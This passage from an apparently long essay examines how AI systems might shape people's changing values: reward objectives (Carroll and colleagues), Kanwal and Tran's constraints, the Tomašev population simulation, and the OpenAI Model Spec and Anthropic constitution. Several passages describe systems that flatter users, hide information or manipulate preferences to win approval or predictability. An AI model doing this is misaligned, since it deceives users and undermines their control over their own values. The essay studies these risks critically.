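Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. For each objective, the last two columns of the table show what the system would do to Bob, if he starts in his ordinary state, and to Derek.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
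| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
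| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Final reward restricts the system least. Bob's initial views don't count, so ten exposures score 1,000, and even one scores 100, against 10 for doing nothing. With Derek, the best plan is to push him into poetry and stop just before the end, when he is no longer living as a poet and can look back on those years with approval. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore score well by being right, but also by flattering people or hiding information from them.

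Natural shifts reward avoids one kind of lock-in because it lets the person's standards develop as they would have without the system. However, it gives no credit for helping someone develop further than that, and it still pushes Derek into poetry because he would have kept his ambition without the system. Under myopic reward, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts out ordinary, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one.

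Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but which version is right is the question at issue. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward.

The constrained objective forbids any influence at all, so in most of the paper's examples the system can only do nothing. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is meant to be less strict. It allows influence, provided that every version of the person would score the result at least as high as if the system had done nothing:

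EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass the test, the system picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Bob's system fails the test as soon as it shows him anything, because ordinary Bob scores that step 110 points below doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, since inaction always passes its test. ParetoUD also has the odd effect of giving a veto to the reachable versions of Bob, including the conspiracy theorist, who might exist only if the system had created him. This hypothetical Bob could block a different system that would show Bob a careful rebuttal of conspiracy theories.

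Requiring all versions of a person to agree can also permit too much. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD would have an assistant make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie scores this at least as high as being left alone, but it is a strange way to treat someone, and Carroll and colleagues mark the case as hard to assess.

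### Why a fuller description of the person does not help

A natural reply is that we need only one reward function for Bob. His state of mind is part of the world, so we could include it in the description of each step. Stigler and Becker similarly explained changes of taste with a fixed function over more basic goods.

The problem arises at the step where Bob changes from his ordinary self into a conspiracy theorist. The single function has to give that step one number, and we can't tell from the fuller description of Bob whether it should be −100 or 100. If we use his state before the step, we return to real-time reward and all its problems, while using any other rule means choosing another objective.

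Carroll and colleagues also prove that any objective can be written as a single fixed reward function if the reward can depend on the whole history. The function gives zero reward at every step until the last, when it gives the total that the objective assigns to that history. In this sense a stable function always exists, but it is as uninformative as the one that explained a shopper's ten apples and two oranges, and we can write it down only after deciding whose judgement counts.

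We also can't work out the answer from the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired, but the exercise gives her energy, and she is then glad of the nudges and wants more. Her table of scores is identical to Bob's, with "tired" in place of "ordinary" and "energised" in place of "conspiracy theorist". Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores and transitions can produce both results.

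The table arguably leaves out what makes the cases different. For example, Diana may have signed up for the nudges, and the conspiracy content may be false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts and turn them into scores. They are probably right about the scores, but their argument does not rule out asking directly how a change came about, as theories of legitimate value change do.

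### When a change of values is legitimate

Ammann thinks AI developers can go wrong by building systems that cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. A recommender system can cause illegitimate change without anyone intending it. It predicts what users will click on, but its recommendations also affect what they come to like, so it can improve its predictions by making users more predictable. A system can prevent legitimate change by making people's values too explicit, as in value capture, so that they stop exploring what else might matter. Ammann links legitimate change to open-ended exploration that people direct themselves.

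This is why leaving someone's values as they are is not a safe default. It is harder to say what a person needs in order to direct their own exploration. Ruth changed her view of beef partly because her sister argued with her for years, and few people would call that influence illegitimate. Parents, friends and books influence everyone's values, so the test cannot be whether somebody else influenced the person.

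Kanwal and Tran try to state tests that engineers could use. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences and divides those preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The system tries, within five constraints, to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate.

1. Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit.
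2. Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she is not too dissatisfied when she looks back on what happened.
3. Bounded influence: her preferences do not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
4. Epistemic integrity: the system does not increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

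The fourth constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not do. Conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. But a system could also change what Ruth cares about by showing her only true stories, chosen for their effect on her. Someone also has to decide what counts as a factual error, which Kanwal and Tran admit is difficult where reliable evidence is limited.

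Reflective endorsement protects Bob much less. By the end he is a conspiracy theorist who looks back with pleasure, so the constraint has the same fault as final reward: the system can satisfy it by turning him into someone who will approve. Preventing this requires one of the other constraints as well.

Bounded influence looks like the right partner, but the formula needs work. The constraint measures the distance Δ(t) between the person's expected preferences at time t with the system and under the baseline, and requires that

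Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) < δ at every t.

Suppose Ruth would give animal welfare a weight of 0.50 under the baseline, and an assistant moves her to 0.55. If she goes back after a month, the change uses 0.05 of the budget B. If it lasts a year, it uses 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. The rule therefore penalises lasting changes most, even if she reached them by careful thought. Δ(t) measures how far she is from the baseline, not how fast she moved, although Kanwal and Tran present the second condition as a limit on speed. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If an assistant were equally likely to move Ruth to 0.3 or to 0.7, her expected weight would still be 0.50 and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would fix this last problem.

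The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system's effects with those of a human tutor. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

Inner coherence is the least convincing of the five as a test of moral change. John Newton had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it, so his layers may have agreed closely. A pamphlet that troubled his conscience would have increased the conflict between them. Ruth's ten years of doubt would count against an assistant that encouraged her to think about animals, but not against one that kept her attention on lunch. A generous limit would allow some doubt, but the rule would still count doubt against the assistant.

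Keeping options open can also conflict with what people want. The Russian nobleman asked his wife to help him close off an option, and anyone who makes a promise does something similar. Kanwal and Tran apply this constraint mainly when the system is unsure what the person wants. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, since people often bind themselves because they are unsure what they will want later.

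They don't claim their five constraints are the only reasonable ones, and they leave all the limits for others to set. A test based on accountability could be a useful addition. Ruth knew that her sister was trying to persuade her, and could answer back or leave the room. An assistant might use the same arguments but pick each one because its records showed she was tired and likely to give in. We could ask whether its method would still work if the company told her exactly what the assistant was doing. This test would rule out most manipulation but still allow many nudges to exercise.

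### Simulating a whole population

An assistant that ties one person to her past values is mainly a problem for her, but if most people have such assistants, moral change might slow down in a whole society. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) built a mathematical model of this possibility at Google DeepMind in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A person's values are a point in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 of which concern the whole society and 20 only her own community. Another point, E, represents the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. At each step, her values V shift a little at random, move towards those of her neighbours, and move towards E as she learns from experience. The assistant keeps a running average of her values, M, and pulls her towards it:

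M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV

pull on V = α(M − V).

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and α is how strongly it influences her values. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α doesn't measure how well the assistant serves her.

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed and we ignore the neighbours and the random shifts. Each person then trails behind E by a constant number of steps:

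lag = (1 + α/λ) / w,

where w is how fast she learns from experience. At the default setting of w = 0.05, someone whose assistant has no pull is 20 steps behind. With α and λ both at the default of 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. If α rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind, but if the assistant also updates faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag returns to 40.

She may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture of them is out of date, but the gap between V and M depends only on λ and the speed of change. The gap is so small at the default settings that she uses the assistant more than 99% of the time, whether she is 40 steps behind or 120. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding any gap there is.

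Sudden changes in E have a similar effect. When E shifted sharply and α stayed at 0.1, people fell behind but soon recovered. With α at 0.5, they remained far behind and kept using their assistants. Recovery was slowest when the pull was strong (α above 0.25) and updating was slow (λ below 0.1).

In one extension, society's conditions, such as laws and institutions, depend partly on what people value. The lag then also slows the change in conditions, which the paper calls "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people's values as fast as people learn from experience, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, even when assistants have no pull. That fraction falls to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α is five times λ.

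The simulation also shows communities losing their distinct values. If two groups do best with values of +1 and −1, strong social influence moves both to 0, which suits neither. When conditions are stable, this loss comes entirely from neighbours' influence, because each assistant catches up with its user and stops pulling. In another version of the model, assistants also contribute by pulling everyone towards one set of values chosen by the developer.

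These results follow closely from the model's assumptions. An assistant that pulls people towards their past will slow them down when the world is changing, and since the pull brings them no benefit in the model, its best strength must be zero. The model is useful for showing how the effects combine and why faster updating helps, but it does not measure how strongly a real assistant pulls.

A bigger difficulty is that E stands for the right values to have. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can also reward worse values, for example when a society stops protecting human rights, and that an anchor to the past might then protect people. In the model, their resistance would count as a failure to adapt. The paper's proposed remedy, an assistant that weakens its pull when its user falls behind E, has the same difficulty. The assistant would need to estimate which values the user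 ought to have, so the remedy again relies on a privileged reward.

The simulated population also never ages, so the model leaves out cohort replacement and cannot show whether assistants would slow or speed up the moral change that results from it. Assistants might slow that change if young people formed their first views with systems that had learned from their parents, or speed it up by exposing young people to more ideas.

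### Evidence that AI systems change people's minds

Tomašev and colleagues cite several experiments showing that AI systems can influence opinions and beliefs. In one from 2023, people who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy issue moved towards that side. In another, published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing. A third, from 2024, found that short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Bob's system could evidently work in the other direction too.

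The conspiracy experiment is the most informative about lasting change because the researchers followed up with participants later. But belief in a conspiracy is a belief about facts, and people can give it up without changing their values. The policy views in the writing experiment are closer to values, although people can also change their minds about a policy because they have new beliefs about its effects.

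Evidence from ordinary life is stronger in one respect, since people are not responding to a single conversation in a study. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those who left followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This suggests that a platform that selects what people see can affect their political attitudes. The experiment does not isolate the effect of that selection, because those who left also lost contact with friends and had more free time.

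Researchers could test whether AI assistants change people's values by giving a randomly chosen group access to one. They would question everyone in the study at least three times over several years, asking about beliefs and values separately. A comparison group is essential because people's answers change even without an assistant, as they did within days in the kidney-allocation study.

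## Written standards and richer descriptions of value as targets for AI

A study like that would take years, but developers have to decide now how an assistant should treat people whose values may be changing. Some researchers think developers should stop trying to satisfy each user's preferences, past or present. An assistant could instead follow written standards for how assistants behave, or work from a fuller description of what the user cares about. Either approach has to let people revise both their values and the standards, without making the standards so easy to change that no one can be held accountable to them.

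### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with norms for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant does. They think developers already do something like this. Developers describe raters' choices as preferences, but they usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The choices are therefore evidence about a standard, and only indirectly about what the raters want for themselves.

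On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what she wanted in one setting carries over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without claiming to know which is better. It respects her values, which can take priority over what she asks for at the moment, and it lets them change but doesn't manipulate her. It also considers other people, so it would refuse to help an angry user hurt someone and might try to talk the user out of it.

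Suppose Omar asks an assistant in January to help him eat more healthily. One Friday in March, he asks it to order a burger and fries. An assistant that satisfies his latest preference will order the meal and may suggest another burger the next Friday. An assistant that holds him to his January preference will refuse, even if he has since given up the diet for good reasons.

Under the role standard, the assistant should probably order the burger, since it is Omar's dinner and harms nobody else. It might mention the diet once, because he asked for help with it. It should not conclude from one meal that he has stopped caring about his health. If he orders burgers three weeks in a row, it can ask whether he still wants help, and accept his answer. Someone else might read the norms as allowing the assistant to argue harder, since Omar's values can take priority over his request.

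The case is harder if Omar said in January, "Don't order me fast food, even if I beg." Like the Russian nobleman, he would be asking to be protected from his later self. A standard could settle this in advance by requiring the assistant to keep any limit a user sets until a day after the user asks to lift it. Omar then couldn't drop the diet just because he was hungry, but he could drop it the next day. Anyone with the records could check whether the assistant had waited.

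Under such a standard, the assistant's duties to Omar don't depend on what he values, so they stay the same however often he changes his mind about food.

Changing the duties themselves would require agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people a system affects should negotiate its norms, and they favour norms that nobody could reasonably reject. Counting everyone's vote equally is not always the fairest method. If most raters don't notice insults aimed at a minority, a system that follows the majority will learn to produce them, so developers might give more weight to the people the insults would hurt.

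People may not agree on what standards an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that those who disagree can often use separate systems, as long as these do little harm to others, and that there is reason to hope for agreement on at least minimal safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. The last suggestion is the weakest, because someone, often the developer, has to decide what people would have agreed to. But they are probably right that norms for a role are easier to agree on than a single scale for ranking all outcomes. For example, Omar and his doctor may disagree about burgers but still agree that an assistant should not lie about what is in them.

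### Thicker descriptions of value

An assistant that is supposed to respect Omar's values still needs to know what they are, but alignment research gives it little help. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that 79% of the 94 papers it reviewed neither defined nor described values, and that 91% did not identify whose values they meant. It also classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but its annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence. The review objects that preferences can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. It also warns that researchers are replacing human raters with language models, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the result.

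*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would record the reasons for a value and its connections to other values. A ranking shows only that Omar put salad above burgers in January, while a thick model might record his reason, that he wanted enough energy to play football with his daughter. In a similar example from the paper, a user mentions "healthy living" and an assistant asks which aspect of health matters to them. The answer might be joy in physical activity rather than good test results.

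These models need some way to keep out impulses, fads and slogans. Edelman and colleagues describe four:

- limit what a value can be about, for example by excluding things people want only as a means, such as wealth
- require a link to real practices or situations in which people rely on the value
- check that the value serves some basic function, such as helping people with different interests live together
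- require it to improve on an earlier value.

The last of these is directly relevant to changes in values. A new value might count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the person one is talking to may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

Ruth might similarly realise that she valued her family's Sunday tradition for the gathering and not the beef. The stew's score for tradition would then rise from 2 to 6, the same as the roast's. Since the stew already scores higher for animal welfare, it would have the higher total score at every weight she took seriously. Her sister could examine and dispute Ruth's reason for changing the score.

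But a self-serving change can take the same form. The nobleman could say that in his youthful generosity he had overlooked a duty to his own children. Other people would still have to judge whether he had corrected an omission or was making an excuse.

Oliver Klingefjord, who co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, developed one way of eliciting values for such a model with colleagues, called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some participants who at first wanted to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible, came to care about whether she could consult mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. The method records each value as a set of things to pay attention to.

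Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser, in that situation, by moving from one value to another. These judgements link the values into a "moral graph", and an algorithm uses the links to identify the values the group considers wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

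That is an impressive level of agreement on such a divisive subject, but people can consider a process fair even when its results are poor. The method also doesn't include training a system on the values. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system in ways users would endorse, and they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

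The interviews may also create some of the values they record. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what users think from suggestions they merely accepted, and they use a language model as their own interviewer. Filtering out slogans could also remove convictions. Someone who believes that scripture forbids abortion has a view about what is right, but a list of things to pay attention to may leave that view out.

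Thick models could make an assistant more accountable, because Omar could read its description of him and correct it. But if the assistant rewrote the description after every conversation, its developer could defend almost anything the assistant did by pointing to Omar's latest recorded values. To check the assistant's conduct, Omar would need to know what the description contained when the assistant acted.

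### Published specifications

Two leading AI companies publish standards for their own systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "transparency and accountability tool". Users and outside developers can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. The way a user writes can change a default such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

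OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity directly, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. The models instead follow ranked instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Some provisions also restrict how the models may influence people. One commits OpenAI to training them for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders will find that commitment hard to check, because it concerns the company's intentions in training.

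OpenAI keeps a dated record of changes to the Spec in its *Model Release Notes*, which list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Limits on what systems may do on a user's behalf without agreement; a clearer ranking of instructions |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; a new section that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant |
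| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarified principles on relationships with teenagers; guidance on false premises; a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits |

Dates like these help outsiders check what a system did. Suppose a mother complains about a conversation ChatGPT had with her fifteen-year-old in July 2026. The notes list no revision between December and August, so she can compare the conversation with the December text, including its principles for teenagers. OpenAI could not defend the conversation by citing a change made in August. If the conversation had happened in November 2025, the principles for teenagers would not yet have applied, though the general safety rules would have.

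A learned score would help her much less. Suppose she found out that the reply her child received scored 1.3 and a more cautious one scored 1.1. She would know which reply the training favoured, but not what the company had promised to do or whether the reply her child received broke any rule. Retraining might reverse the scores without anyone announcing a change of policy. Even if the developer dated and archived the scores, she could not work out from them what to complain about.

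Companies use written standards alongside learned scores. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its constitution to produce training data and rank responses. A model's behaviour can still depart from the written standard. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong thing or miss unusual cases, and that a model may generalise from its training in unintended ways.

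OpenAI tests its own models with a published set of examples that covers as much of the Spec as possible, with a few for each part. It says that compliance has improved over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of Anthropic's claims about values, although nobody had independently evaluated the company's approach. A published standard makes independent evaluation easier but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

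Outsiders also need to see the text a company actually uses if they are to judge its model by that standard. Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Outsiders had to rely on this leaked version until Anthropic published the full text on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

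### Objections to written standards

A written standard can be too vague to settle what an AI system should do. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a system for the answers to a take-home exam. If its instructions are to "be helpful", it could give the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts as a compromise. Adding "be safe" might make the system refuse to give any medical advice.

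Edelman and colleagues count the Model Spec among texts with this weakness, but their criticism applies better to a bare list of principles. The Spec ranks instructions by authority and gives examples of replies that comply and replies that don't. OpenAI compares the need for such guidance to a constitution's need for case law, and Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. The comparison is limited because a court publishes its rulings and people can cite them later, whereas a model interprets the Spec in millions of private conversations.

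More precise rules can be hard to apply to new situations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced its first constitution partly because Claude struggled to do this. Azar describes the new version as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

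Principles can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but it is harder to show that a system has violated a principle than a precise rule. If a standard required only concern for Omar's long-term well-being, the assistant could claim to comply whether it ordered the burger or refused. A rule to mention his diet once and then do as he asks would be easy to check, but it might be a bad rule for someone with an eating disorder. Precise rules seem most useful where a company's interests conflict with its users', as with hidden advertising, because the company has the most reason to abuse its discretion there.

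A second objection is that the people who write these texts have too much power. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several parts of the company approve the final version. Members of the public can comment but not vote, though OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to their comments. This process falls far short of the negotiation among everyone affected that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

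Anthropic's constitution for Claude credits Anthropic staff, other contributors and several Claude models. It runs to over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version better suited to them.

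Defenders of written standards can reply that people also hold power over a learned score, since someone chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides when to retrain, usually out of public view. A published text at least gives critics something definite to object to, but it does not give them a way to make the company listen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also call for democratic bodies with authority over AI systems.

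Written standards can also fall behind moral change. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that AI systems should remain adaptable as values evolve. A standard written in Britain in 1780 might have required an assistant to help any lawful merchant, including a slave trader. Even a rule meant to be neutral can embed a moral view. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without first asking for an ethical justification. This respects the user's freedom, but it also treats selling tobacco as an ordinary business. If most people came to see the tobacco trade as a serious wrong, the example would be out of date until OpenAI changed it.

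Companies can revise their texts quickly, as OpenAI did four times in under a year. Many rules also leave room for moral change without revision. An assistant that must not deceive people can help Ruth think about beef, or a country think about tobacco, whatever they conclude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose different standards for different systems, which should keep one outdated text from holding everyone back.

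Revising a written standard too easily may be the greater danger, because a standard that stays too close to current behaviour could end up excusing it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour at most three months ahead of the present. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec.

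OpenAI answers that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is a good reason to prefer them to a score that shifts without notice. But besides publishing the new wording, the company should explain each revision and answer for earlier conduct under the rules that applied at the time, just as a borrower who no longer believes in repaying debts still owes the money.
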